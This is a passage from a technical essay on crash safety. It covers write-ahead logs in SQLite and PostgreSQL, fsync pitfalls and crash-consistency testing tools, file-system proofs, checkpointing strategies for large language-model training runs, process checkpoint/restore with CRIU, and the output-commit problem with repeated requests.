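SQLite avoids much of this machinery. According to its documentation, SQLite's write-ahead mode writes new data to a separate log file and leaves the original content in the database file. Each log entry, called a frame in the source code, holds the complete new content of one page. A transaction commits when SQLite writes a frame with a commit marker. From time to time, SQLite copies the committed pages back into the database file, an operation called a checkpoint.

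The design needs no undo pass. If a kill interrupts T2 from the example, its frames have no commit marker after them, and its changes never reached the database file. Redo doesn't need to compare LSNs either, because copying a complete page into place twice gives the same result as copying it once. Repeating the copy also repairs a page torn during copying, provided the log is still intact. However, changing a single byte adds a whole page to the log.

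After a hard kill, the log file can remain on disk next to the database, according to SQLite's description of the file format. It can contain committed transactions that SQLite has not yet copied back, so anyone who mistakes it for a leftover temporary file and deletes it also deletes those transactions.

PostgreSQL also manages without an undo pass, because it keeps old versions of rows, as the Postgres design of 1987 did.

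### What a commit costs

Under the commit rule, a transaction must wait until the storage device confirms that it has the log records. The length of the wait depends heavily on the device. Percona's *fsync performance storage devices* measured it on an ordinary hard disk, and Poder's *Using Postgres pg_test_fsync tool for testing low latency writes* (2025) compared two solid-state drives.

| Device | Time for one durable write | Writes per second, one after another |
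|---|---|---|
| Hard disk, 7,200 rpm (Percona) | 18 milliseconds | About 56 |
| Samsung 990 Pro, a consumer drive (Poder) | 1.6 milliseconds | About 609 |
| Micron 7400, an enterprise drive (Poder) | 0.024 milliseconds | About 42,000 |

The enterprise drive was nearly seventy times faster than the consumer drive, mainly because its capacitors store enough energy to save its cache if the electricity fails. The drive can therefore safely confirm a write as soon as the data are in the cache. Poder tested only one drive of each kind, on differently configured file systems, so the ratio is only a rough guide. On the consumer drive, a write that went no further than the operating system's cache took 2 microseconds, while a durable write took about 800 times as long.

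Group commit reduces the number of disk flushes without weakening the durability guarantee, because the database writes the commit records of several transactions to disk in one operation. PostgreSQL does this automatically on a small scale, since transactions that finish while one flush is in progress can share the next. An administrator can also set `commit_delay`, which makes the first transaction in a group wait briefly for others to join.

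Albe (2025), in *commit_delay for better performance*, measured how delaying commits affects throughput on a laptop. The laptop's drive was too fast to be a bottleneck, so he limited it to 1,000 operations per second, a kind of limit that cloud customers also face. Without a delay, the database completed 1,576 transactions per second and used all 1,000 operations. With a one-millisecond delay, it completed 2,738 transactions per second, 74 percent more, using only 600 operations. Each disk operation served between four and five transactions, up from about one and a half. With a two-millisecond delay, the rate fell back to 2,051 because the extra waiting slowed transactions more than sharing disk operations sped them up.

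The gain can be larger when commits are the main bottleneck. PostgreSQL's developers improved group commit in 2012, and Haas (2012), in *new group commit behavior not helping?*, reproduced a colleague's roughly tenfold speedup on a benchmark the colleague had designed to favour the change.

Group commit makes each transaction wait longer, and on fast drives this wait can exceed the time spent writing the log. Nguyen and colleagues measured LeanStore, a research storage engine that gives each worker thread its own log and has a single thread commit transactions for all of them. Under heavy load, transactions took 1.8 seconds on average to commit, including 12 microseconds to run the transaction itself. Writing the log took about 8 percent of the time. The rest was spent queueing and checking that the transactions each one depended on had committed. The team had the workers write small batches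 and do these checks in parallel, and reports that this reduced commit times to less than a millisecond. These figures don't apply to PostgreSQL, whose single shared log has different bottlenecks.

Administrators who find the wait too long can drop the commit rule by turning off `synchronous_commit`. PostgreSQL then reports success before the log is on disk. A crash can lose the most recent transactions, but it won't leave any of them partly applied. That loss may be acceptable for page-view counts, but not for the invoice program's ledger.

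### Where the log's protection ends

A write-ahead log protects only the data whose changes go through it, and only if the drive has stored what it reports as stored. If the invoice program keeps its ledger in a database, killing the program can no longer leave a half-written line. The program can also use one transaction to write the ledger entry and a note that a receipt is due, so that a crash leaves either both or neither.

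Recovery can't treat the emailed receipt like a database page. If the program sends the email before committing and a crash happens in between, the undo pass removes the ledger entry, but the supplier still has the receipt. If the program commits first, a crash can happen before the email is sent. Redo can't compare LSNs to determine whether the email was sent, because the supplier's inbox has no LSN for the database to read.

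ARIES has a similar problem with files on the database's own machine. When a transaction deletes a table, the database may have to erase a file, and it can't undo that unless it has logged the file's entire contents. ARIES therefore postpones the erasure until the transaction is certain to commit. It logs the erasure as a pending action, and if the database crashes before erasing the file, the redo pass erases it.

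The same approach would get the receipt sent eventually. The program would commit a note that an email is pending, send the email, and then mark the note as done. If the program were killed after sending the email but before marking the note, the note would still be pending, and the restarted program would send the email again. The supplier would then get two receipts, whereas erasing a file twice does no damage.

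## Where crash safety fails and how it is tested

A write-ahead log works only if data reach the disk in the intended order. Programs control that order with `fsync` and a few other system calls, but programmers often omit a call or rely on behavior that the file system doesn't guarantee. These mistakes can stay hidden for years, until a machine loses power at the wrong moment.

### Replacing a file safely

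Many programs keep their data in ordinary files instead of a database. Suppose the invoice program has to replace its ledger file with a new version. If it empties the old file and then writes the new contents, a kill between the two steps leaves no ledger at all. The common recipe avoids this:

1. Write the new contents to a temporary file in the same directory.
2. Call `fsync` on the temporary file.
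3. Rename the temporary file to the ledger's name, which replaces the old ledger in one step.
4. Call `fsync` on the directory.

The University of Washington's *Lecture* on crash consistency gives the recipe without the last step and asks students whether it is safe.

If the program skips the first `fsync`, the rename can reach the disk before the contents do. A power cut between the two can leave the ledger file empty and the old version gone. Programs lost data this way in 2009, when the Linux file system ext4 began to delay allocating disk space for new data (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, 2018; a different Mohan from the ARIES author). Many file systems now detect this pattern and save the contents first, but no standard requires them to.

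If the program skips the second `fsync`, the contents are safe but the rename may exist only in memory, because a rename changes the directory, not the file. After a power cut, the old ledger can reappear, intact but out of date.

The result is worse if the program has deleted something that the old version needs. The database LevelDB lists its data files in a manifest and keeps the name of the latest manifest in a small file called CURRENT. To switch manifests, LevelDB renames a new CURRENT into place and then deletes the old manifest. If only the deletion reaches the disk, the old CURRENT remains and refers to a manifest that no longer exists.

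Flushes also differ between systems. On macOS, `fsync` alone doesn't make data durable, and programs have to use a separate command. *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) argues that a successful `fsync` guarantees durability only for data written through the same file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file. If so, reopening a file and flushing it doesn't guarantee that earlier writes are durable.

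### What applications took for granted

*All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) compared six Linux file systems in 16 configurations. Its tool, BOB, recorded the disk writes of small test programs and saved different selections of them to imitate crashes. In ext3's "ordered" mode, data appended to one file reached the disk before a later rename of another file, but in ext4's "ordered" mode the rename could reach the disk first.

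A second tool, ALICE, looks for applications that depend on such behaviour. The user supplies a workload, such as adding a record to a database, and a checker script that inspects the database after a crash. ALICE records the workload's system calls and splits them into the smallest changes that could reach the disk separately. It then builds the sets of files that a crash would leave if only some of those changes had been saved, and runs the checker on each set.

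In the example for GDBM, a simple database, the workload inserts one record and then prints "Done". The checker requires exactly one record if the crash comes after "Done", and accepts either zero or one if it comes earlier.

The team tested eleven widely used applications and found 60 vulnerabilities, places where the code was correct only if the file system behaved in a particular way. Of these, 25 could stop an application from opening its data, 17 made some reads or writes fail, 12 lost data and 5 caused silent errors. Seven applications needed writes to reach the disk in an order that they had not enforced. Six did not flush a directory when they needed to. Several had careful procedures for repairing their main data but could not handle garbage at the end of the log that the repair depended on.

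The count of 60 vulnerabilities overstates the danger at the time because ALICE assumes a file system with very weak crash guarantees. With models of real file systems, it found 10 vulnerabilities on the safest version of ext3, 17 on ext4 and 31 on btrfs. GDBM, Git and Mercurial were not designed to guarantee anything after a crash. SQLite's write-ahead mode had no vulnerabilities, and PostgreSQL had one, which its documentation already described.

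Developers often dismissed vulnerabilities that no current file system would expose. This is risky because the 2009 change to ext4 caused widespread data loss in unchanged applications that had relied on the same kind of assumption.

### When the flush itself fails

`fsync` can report an error, for instance when the drive cannot write a block. Around 2018, PostgreSQL's developers discovered that they had been handling these errors wrongly. During a checkpoint, PostgreSQL flushes its table files and then discards the part of the log it no longer needs. One user's storage failed during the flush, so PostgreSQL called `fsync` again. The second call succeeded, and PostgreSQL discarded that part of the log.

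When PostgreSQL's first `fsync` call failed, Linux marked the unwritten pages as clean, so the second call had nothing to write. The changes were then in neither the tables nor the log. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports that PostgreSQL had been using `fsync` incorrectly for 20 years.

Linux does not keep pages dirty after a failed write because lower layers have already retried by then, and another identical attempt is unlikely to succeed, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)*. Keeping all the unwritten data could also exhaust the machine's memory. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* reports that FreeBSD has kept the pages dirty since 1999, so a later `fsync` tries to write them again.

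PostgreSQL now crashes on purpose when `fsync` fails, then rebuilds its state from the log. This follows the crash-only approach of turning a detected fault into a crash. MySQL and MongoDB's storage engine have changed similarly.

Rebello and colleagues tested whether applications could now cope with failed disk writes. They made single writes fail under ext4, XFS and Btrfs, and all three file systems marked the failed page as clean. On ext4 and XFS, programs could still read the new data from the kernel's cache, although it had not reached the disk. Btrfs went back to the old data. They then built a simulated file system that reproduced this behavior and ran five databases on it, inserting or updating one record at a time.

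None of the five handled every case correctly. Redis ignored the result of `fsync` and reported to its client that the write had succeeded. After PostgreSQL's deliberate crash, restarting only the server left the failed log entry in the kernel's cache, so recovery could accept it and apply a transaction that PostgreSQL had already reported as failed. Restarting the machine would have emptied the cache, and recovery would have rejected the entry. An invoice program that recorded a payment again after the reported failure could end up with two ledger entries for it.

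PostgreSQL avoids this error if it bypasses the kernel's cache when writing the log. It could still lose data on ext4 in a mode that reports a failed write one flush late. These results come from a simulator and a very simple workload. Rebello and colleagues note that a more complex workload might produce more errors or hide some.

On OpenZFS, `fsync` never returns an error and instead waits until the storage recovers. *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can't fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes rare cases in which `fsync` reported success after the storage came back, even though the data was not on disk.

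### Acknowledged writes lost in a cluster

Some distributed databases acknowledge a write once several machines have it in memory, without waiting for any of them to flush it to disk. Their designers assume that the machines won't all crash together. *Why fsync()*, from the data-streaming software vendor Redpanda, argues that losing unflushed data on one machine can be enough to lose it everywhere.

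Suppose machines A and B have confirmed a payment record and machine C hasn't received it yet. B loses power and restarts without the record. If A then drops off the network, B and C form a majority of the three and carry on without the record. When A returns, it discards its copy to match B and C.

The Jepsen project tests distributed databases for such losses. It crashes machines and cuts network links while clients are using the database, then compares the clients' records of which operations succeeded with the data the database kept. Continuent, which sells a competing product, summarises Jepsen's recent findings on Galera Cluster, which keeps copies of a MariaDB or MySQL database on several machines. When several machines crashed close together, the cluster lost transactions that it had told clients were committed, even though recovery reported no problem. It lost others when one machine's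 crash coincided with a break in the network.

Jepsen also examined NATS, a messaging system. Synadia, the company behind it, replied that operators can choose between speed and durability by setting how often NATS flushes messages to disk. With an interval of ten seconds, a power failure across the whole cluster could lose roughly the last ten seconds of messages.

### Why killing the process is a weak test

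Developers can easily test a program with `kill -9`, but this misses most of the failures above, because the kernel still holds every completed write. If the program made 20 writes since its last flush, a kill between writes can leave only 21 states. After a power cut, any combination of the 20 writes may be missing, which allows up to 2^20 states, or about a million, though the file system's ordering rules exclude some of them.

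Only six of the 60 vulnerabilities ALICE found involved a gap between system calls, the kind that a process kill can expose. Pillai and colleagues found that these tended to do less damage than the others, perhaps because developers can reproduce them easily.

Destroying a virtual machine is a better test, but each attempt shows only one of the many states that a crash could leave.

### Crashing after every step

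To leave less to chance, a tester can work systematically, first running the program once and listing every write, flush and outgoing request. For each item, the tester starts the program from a fresh state, crashes it just after that step, runs recovery and checks an invariant, a condition that must hold wherever the crash happened. For the ledger, the invariant might be that every line is whole and no payment reported as recorded is missing. To imitate a power cut, the tester also discards different selections of the unflushed writes.

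With N steps, this takes N crashes, before counting those selections. The tester should crash the recovery code too, and if recovery has M steps, covering every combination of a first and a second crash takes N × M runs. Programmers easily overlook this second crash. Gatla, Hameed and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Robust File System Checkers* that people commonly assume file-system repair tools will finish without interruption.

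Testing external effects requires a stand-in, such as a dummy payment service that counts the payments a program makes. Researchers now test AI agents similarly by interrupting their tool calls.

Mohan and colleagues tested file systems themselves by crashing them systematically. A file system has to work for every possible program, and a tester can't try every program. They studied 26 crash bugs that users had reported over five years and found that 24 could be reproduced with no more than three main operations on an empty file system. All 26 involved a crash just after a flush.

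The tool ACE generates short sequences of file-system operations, and a second tool, CrashMonkey, simulates a crash after a flush. CrashMonkey then lets the file system recover and compares the flushed files with a reference copy. Crashing only after flushes keeps the number of cases manageable and makes the correct result clear, since flushed data must survive.

ACE generated 3.37 million sequences, which took two days to test on 780 virtual machines. The team estimated that renting similar machines would cost $861. The tools reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs and found ten new ones, eight in btrfs and two in F2FS. Seven of the btrfs bugs had existed since 2014. One bug broke the all-or-nothing rename that the ledger recipe depends on, so a crash could leave neither the old file nor the new one. It appeared only if the program had just flushed an unrelated file in the same directory, which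 few developers would think to try.

CrashMonkey never simulates a crash in the middle of an operation and doesn't reorder writes, so it would miss many bugs in the file system's basic logging. *Finding and Analyzing Crash-Consistency Bugs* (2022) presents a later tester for file systems on persistent memory (memory that keeps its contents without power). This tester reuses ACE's sequences and also tries different subsets of the writes in progress.

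### Random kills in production

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing failures in a running service to see whether it handles them. The best-known tool is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers while customers are using the service.

Killing a process at random moments is a poor way to find brief periods of vulnerability. Suppose a job takes ten seconds and is vulnerable for one millisecond. Each random kill has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting that millisecond, so a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once takes about 30,000 kills. A systematic test, which kills the process at each step on a list, hits it on the first pass if the vulnerable step is on the list.

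Chaos engineering is better at finding problems that nobody thought to list. It tests the supervising software, retries and other services under real load, so it might reveal a retry storm that would never occur on a developer's idle laptop. Failures during these tests affect real customers, so it makes sense to do the systematic testing first.

### What a proof covers

Testing can't rule out bugs in cases that nobody tried. In 2015 a group at MIT published FSCQ, a file system with a proof of crash safety checked by the Coq proof assistant.

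Each operation in FSCQ has a specification of what must be true before the operation starts, what is true when it finishes, and what is true if a crash interrupts it. Suppose a disk block contains 10, and the file system writes 20 and then 30 to it without a flush. In FSCQ's model of the disk, a crash afterwards may leave 10, 20 or 30. After a flush, only 30 is possible. The proof shows that recovery reaches a correct state from every disk state that the model allows after a crash. It also covers crashes during recovery, because recovery can start again from any state that an interrupted recovery can leave.

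The theorem applies only to disks that behave like the model, writing each block whole and keeping everything they report as flushed. A drive that ignores flush commands can lose data under FSCQ, just as it can under ext4.

The proof also does not cover the code around the verified part. Tests with CrashMonkey showed that FSCQ could lose data that a program had saved with `fdatasync`, a variant of `fsync`. Mohan and colleagues traced the bug to an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C, and FSCQ's developers fixed it.

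Yxv6, a file system published by a University of Washington group in 2016, uses an automated solver instead of a handwritten proof. The solver checks that the specification permits every state the code can leave after a crash and recovery. Mohan and colleagues ran their 300 single-operation sequences on Yxv6 and reported no bugs, but this is only a light test. Neither proof covers the applications that use the file system, so an invoice program that doesn't call `fsync` can still lose its ledger.

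## Checkpoints for long computations and model training

A database can recover by replaying its log because each transaction changes only a few pages. Training a language model changes almost every parameter every few seconds, so logging these changes would mean writing about as much data as saving the whole model each time. Training runs and large scientific simulations therefore save their entire state at intervals. After a crash, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

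Mainframe operators already saved checkpoints in 1974, when Young asked how often they should do so in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. He found various rules of thumb in use, none with much justification.

### How often to save

Suppose a checkpoint halts the job for a time C, the job works for a time t between checkpoints, and failures come on average every M. The job spends C on saving for every t of work, a fraction C/t. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average and destroys t/2 of work. This happens once every M, so it costs a fraction t/(2M). The total loss is about

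C/t + t/(2M).

Frequent saving makes the first term large and rare saving the second. The derivative with respect to t is −C/t² + 1/(2M), which is zero when

t = √(2CM).

The two terms are then equal, and the loss is √(2C/M). This short derivation follows *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues. Young reached the same interval through a longer derivation that starts from failures arriving at random. For an IBM 360/50 he knew, which failed about every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint, he recommended a checkpoint every 21 minutes.

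*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. With that value of M, the formula gives:

| Time to save (C) | Best interval | Time lost, without restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10 percent |
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3 percent |

Making each save twelve times faster cuts the loss only by a factor of about 3.5, because the loss grows with the square root of the save time. The interval doesn't have to be exact. An operator who saves half as often as the formula recommends loses 13 percent instead of 10 in the first case. Restarts add about another 5 percent if each takes ten minutes, whatever the interval.

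Young's approximation works when failures are rare compared with the interval. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for several failures in one interval and for failures during a restart. His estimate is

t = √(2CM) × [1 + (1/3)√(C/2M) + (1/9)(C/2M)] − C

if C is less than 2M, and t = M otherwise. It keeps the total run time within 0.2 percent of the best possible in his model. For a 60-second save on the Llama 3 figures, the refinement hardly matters, since the interval only falls from 19.3 to 18.6 minutes. But if a machine fails every 15 minutes and takes 5 minutes to save, Young's formula gives 12.2 minutes and Daly's gives 9.1. Daly simulated that case with a ten-minute restart, and the simple model's predictions of run time failed completely while the new ones stayed close.

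Daly also found that the restart time has no effect on the best interval. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) maximised the share of time spent on useful work and got an interval that does depend on restart time. For a machine that fails hourly, saves in 30 seconds and restarts in 16 minutes, they recommend 9.2 minutes instead of 7.7. Their model seems to leave out failures during recovery, which Daly's includes, so I would trust Daly here, though the choice makes little practical difference.

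A more serious doubt is whether failures arrive at random. Young admitted that they often come in groups, because people believe they have fixed the cause of a failure when they haven't. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that other statistical distributions fit the failures of real machines better, including some in which failures are most common early in a run. In that case, the best intervals would get longer as the run continues. Nobody knows exactly how far a fixed interval falls short in such cases, but it seems good enough in many of them.

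### What a training checkpoint contains

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In each step, thousands of GPUs process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight. An optimizer then applies the changes. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a job needs these averages as well as the weights to resume as if it had never stopped.

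| Part of the checkpoint | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The training so far is lost |
| Optimizer state | Updates are badly scaled until the averages build up again |
| Position in the data | The model trains on some text twice or skips some |
| Step count | The optimizer uses the wrong learning rate |
| Random-number state | Training continues, but nobody can reproduce the original run exactly |

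Except for the first, these omissions may not cause an error message. The job appears to run normally, and the damage shows up later, if at all. For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta raised the learning rate (the size of the updates) over 8,000 steps and then lowered it to a hundredth of its peak over 1.2 million. If a restart near the end had reset the step count to zero, the updates would have grown up to a hundred times too large. *LLMTailor* (2026), a tool for assembling checkpoints from separately saved layers of a model, was written partly because an existing merging tool keeps only the weights. Without the optimizer state, the merged checkpoint is useless for resuming training.

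A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds a slice of the state. If some slices in a checkpoint come from step 500 and others from step 600, together they make a model that training never produced. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes the domino effect, which can occur when processes save checkpoints independently. When one process returns to its last checkpoint, any process that received a message it sent after that checkpoint must go back too. Those rollbacks can force others, possibly back to the start of the job.

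Synchronous training avoids this because all GPUs finish a step together and can save at that point. To make the checkpoint atomic, every worker can write its slice to a new location, and the software can write a small marker only after all workers have confirmed that their data are durable, to show that the checkpoint is complete. Recovery ignores any checkpoint without a marker. SQLite's commit marker uses the same method, but here it is applied across thousands of machines. The previous checkpoint must stay on disk until the new one is complete.

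Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because the newest may contain the effects of a fault discovered during a save. Some faults take much longer to detect. In one Meta run, a faulty machine caused 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion to jump by more than ten million. Any checkpoint saved afterwards would have preserved the error, as Candea had warned.

Mixing slices from different steps is sometimes harmless. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves a layer only after its weights have changed significantly, and rebuilds the model from layers saved at different steps. In tests on several open models during post-training (the adjustments made after the main training), this reduced total checkpoint size by a factor of up to 22.6 with no measurable loss of quality. Post-training changes some layers much less than others, so the result may not carry over to the main training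 run.

### How often large training runs fail

Llama 3's main training run used about 16,000 GPUs, and the failure of any one of them could force the whole job to restart. Meta traced about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and significant manual work was needed only three times. The job spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training.

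One failure every 3.1 hours among 16,000 GPUs works out to one failure per GPU every five or six years, so the individual machines were not especially unreliable. If failures are independent, a job's mean time between failures is that of a single machine divided by the number of machines.

Operators have since reduced the losses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 percent for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 rate had been about 3.9, assuming eight GPUs per server.

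The problem is larger at 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting everything takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. Setting up the GPUs' connections alone took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. Finding replacement machines could take another five minutes unless the operator kept spares ready.

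The 18-minute figure should be treated with some caution, because at the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail only about every 50 minutes and would train about 80 percent of the time even with ten-minute restarts. But failures may well grow faster than cluster size, since bigger clusters have more complicated networks between buildings. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if network links lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

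Meta divides the GPUs into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. The replicas train on different data and add up their gradients after every step. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. Suppose three replicas are about to train step 100 when a fourth comes back from a failure. While the three compute their gradients, the fourth copies their state from the end of step 99 and contributes a gradient of zeros. All four then apply the same sum, so they end the step with the same weights.

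A failure can also interrupt the exchange of gradients, so a lead GPU in each replica checks whether the others have finished before any of them updates its weights. If any GPU has not finished, they all discard the gradients and retry the step. They have nothing to undo because no weights have changed yet.

In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which the team calculates would raise effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. The team ran this large experiment only once because repeating it would have been too expensive. The evidence that the missing gradients don't harm the model comes from a test with 256 GPUs, where recovery caused some variation during training but did not significantly change the model's final quality.

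### Cheaper checkpoints

*LLMTailor* cites figures showing that checkpointing can take 12 percent of training time and sometimes as much as 43 percent. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that the saved state is too big to write within one training step, and that the storage network is often slower than the training network.

An asynchronous checkpoint stops the job only while the GPUs copy their state, typically to the main memory of their machines. Training then continues while other software writes the copy to disk. Saxena and colleagues put the complete save at several minutes and the pause at seconds. Only the pause counts as C in Young's formula, so with the Llama 3 figures, a job that shortened the pause from 60 seconds to 5 would gain the 7 percentage points in the table above. The new checkpoint isn't durable until the background writing ends, so if the job crashes before then, it has to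 restart from the previous checkpoint.

When tens of thousands of GPUs stop computing at the same time to save a checkpoint, the data centre's power consumption can change by tens of megawatts, which Meta describes as stretching the limits of the grid.

An in-memory checkpoint is kept in the memory of another machine instead of on disk, so it survives the loss of the machine it came from. Systems can combine low-overhead copies in memory at short intervals with higher-overhead copies on disk at longer intervals. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe such multi-level schemes as the state of the art in scientific computing.

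Some systems save the gradients instead of the whole state. Given the weights, the optimizer state and the next gradient, the optimizer always produces the same result, so the gradients can serve as a redo log. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) stores them in compressed form between full checkpoints. On a model with four billion weights, with a full checkpoint every 50 steps, this cut recovery time by 80.4 percent compared with the standard PyTorch method. A variant that keeps an up-to-date copy in memory reduced the time wasted on software failures by a further 37 to 51 percent, but it still had to load the last full checkpoint from storage after a hardware failure.

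*Checkmate* (2025) copies the gradients as they cross the network and sends them to separate machines, which apply them to their own copy of the model. The paper claims that this allows a checkpoint at every training step with virtually no overhead. The method reduces the training time lost to checkpointing but requires programmable network switches and extra machines.

Just-in-time checkpointing saves state only after a failure, copying it from GPUs that hold the same data as the failed one. It adds almost no overhead to a job that never fails. According to *Leto* (2026), it requires every part of the optimizer state to exist in at least two places, which rules out common set-ups that save memory by giving each GPU a different part. Llama 3's training divided its optimizer state in that way. Meta's replicas, in contrast, hold full copies, and a recovering replica fetches its state from the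 others on the same principle.

Methods that rely on surviving memory protect a job when it loses some of its machines, but not when an operator kills the whole job or the building loses power, because there may be no copy left. Meta's system therefore still writes a full checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds per step. If the whole job were killed, it would lose about a quarter of an hour of work on average.

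### Machines that the owner can take back

Cloud companies rent out spare machines at a discount but can take them back at short notice. Amazon has traditionally given two minutes' warning, and Google and Microsoft about 30 seconds, though these terms can change. The program can use the warning to save a final checkpoint and shut down gracefully.

Whether the warning leaves enough time to save a checkpoint depends on the job. Suppose a training step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's large runs, and the warning comes just as a step begins. A job that finishes the step first has 10 seconds left from a 30-second warning, or 100 from a 120-second one. If each machine can write 2 gigabytes per second, it can save 20 gigabytes in the first case and 200 in the second. With the shorter warning, a machine that holds more than 20 gigabytes of state would need to copy it to a neighbour over a faster network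 or fall back on the last regular checkpoint. All machines in the job also have to take part in the save, including those that received no warning.

The ability to save a checkpoint on request is worth having. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a training system to which engineers added this feature while also shortening the interval between regular checkpoints. A model with 123 billion parameters then lost less work to restarts than an earlier model had. The engineers had also made other improvements to the training software, so it is unclear how much the on-request save contributed.

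*TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes interruptions that come with notice from those that crash the job instantly. In the Llama 3 run, only 47 of 466 interruptions were planned. Even on rented machines, hardware can fail without warning, so a job must be able to recover from its regular checkpoints alone. An operator who needs to stop a job urgently can then skip the final save and lose only the work since the last checkpoint.

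### Saving a process from outside

A training program contains code to save the parts of its state that matter. Many programs have no checkpointing code, but Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace (CRIU), the most widely used tool of its kind for Linux, can save their state without it. CRIU freezes a process, writes out its memory and the kernel's records about it, such as its open files, and later recreates the process from the saved data. The restored program continues at the next instruction, and nothing in its memory shows that it stopped.

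CRIU alone can't save what the process has stored on a GPU. Earlier tools intercepted and recorded every call the program made to the GPU, then replayed the calls during the restore. This slowed the program down and didn't work in every case. *CRIUgpu* (2025) adds plugins to CRIU that use newer functions in NVIDIA's and AMD's drivers to save and restore the GPU's state.

Saving everything is convenient, but it makes checkpoints larger than necessary, and they can be restored only on a similar machine with a similar software environment. CRIU doesn't normally copy the contents of ordinary files. If the invoice program had added a line to its ledger after the checkpoint, its restored memory and the ledger would no longer match.

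Network connections are harder still, because half of each connection is on another machine. CRIU won't save a process with an open TCP connection unless the user tells it to, and it can recreate the local half only if the network address is available. The other machine keeps running after the checkpoint, so by the time the process is restored, it may have timed out and closed the connection or received more data. Restoring the connection can work after a short pause, but by the next morning the program will probably have to reconnect, and it may fail if it wasn't written to handle a lost connection.

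### What a restore can't take back

Training is well suited to checkpointing because a training job has almost no effects outside its own machines. If a crash destroys fifteen minutes of work, the GPUs can redo it without affecting anything else. Restoring the invoice program is riskier because it can repeat a payment. Suppose CRIU saves the program at 10:00, it pays the supplier 500 dollars at 10:05, and an operator kills it at 10:10. The restored program has its memory from 10:00, when the invoice was still unpaid, so it pays again. AI agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions in the same way.

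In their 2002 survey, Elnozahy and colleagues call a set of saved states consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. In this case, the bank has received a payment instruction that the restored program has not sent yet, which could never happen without a failure. If both programs belonged to the same operator, the recovery software could also return the bank's program to 10:00. It can't do that to a bank, just as it can't make a cash machine take back the notes it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything that can't be rolled back the "outside world".

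Before a program sends anything to the outside world, the system must ensure that it can recover the program's state at the moment of sending, whatever fails later. This is the output-commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues credit to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. The simplest solution is to save a checkpoint before every output. If each checkpoint takes 60 seconds, a program that sends a thousand emails would spend almost 17 hours saving checkpoints.

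A log can do it for less. Between two unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, a program always does the same thing from the same starting state. If the system logs each of those events in order, it can restore an old checkpoint, feed the events back in, and bring the program to the point it had reached before the crash. The survey distinguishes three ways of writing such a log:

- Pessimistic logging makes the program wait until each event is in stable storage before other processes or the outside world can see any effect of it. Recovery is simple, but normal operation is slower.
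- Optimistic logging writes the events in the background. This is faster in normal operation, but recovery is more complicated.
- Causal logging tries to combine the low overhead of the second with some of the simplicity of the first.

All of them fail if the log omits a source of unpredictability. A program that checks the clock, or a language model that generates words partly at random, may take a different path during the replay unless the log contains the time it read or the words it generated.

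Programs also usually store each incoming message before acting on it, because the sender may not send it again. Without a saved copy, restoring an older checkpoint can erase a message that arrived after it, such as an order to stop.

Even with all this in place, an operator might kill the invoice program just after it sends the payment request. The replay then returns the program to the moment of sending, with the correct amount and supplier, but the log can't show whether the bank acted on the request. Sending it again is safe only if the bank recognises it as a repeat.

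## Idempotent operations and repeated requests

A network failure, like a hard kill, can leave the outcome of a request unclear. If the invoice program gets no reply from the bank, it can't determine whether the request was lost, is still queued, or went through but the reply was lost.

A request may have taken effect even though it returned a server error, according to *Advanced error handling* in the documentation of the payment company Stripe. A program that gets such an error can ask the bank whether the payment exists, but the answer may be "no" while the first request is still in transit. Checking before retrying is therefore not enough unless the program knows how long a request can stay in transit, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) proves.

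### Why nobody can promise exactly-once delivery

A sender knows that its message arrived only when it receives an acknowledgement, which travels over the same unreliable network. The sender could confirm the acknowledgement, but that confirmation can get lost too, so the last message is always unconfirmed no matter how long the exchange continues.

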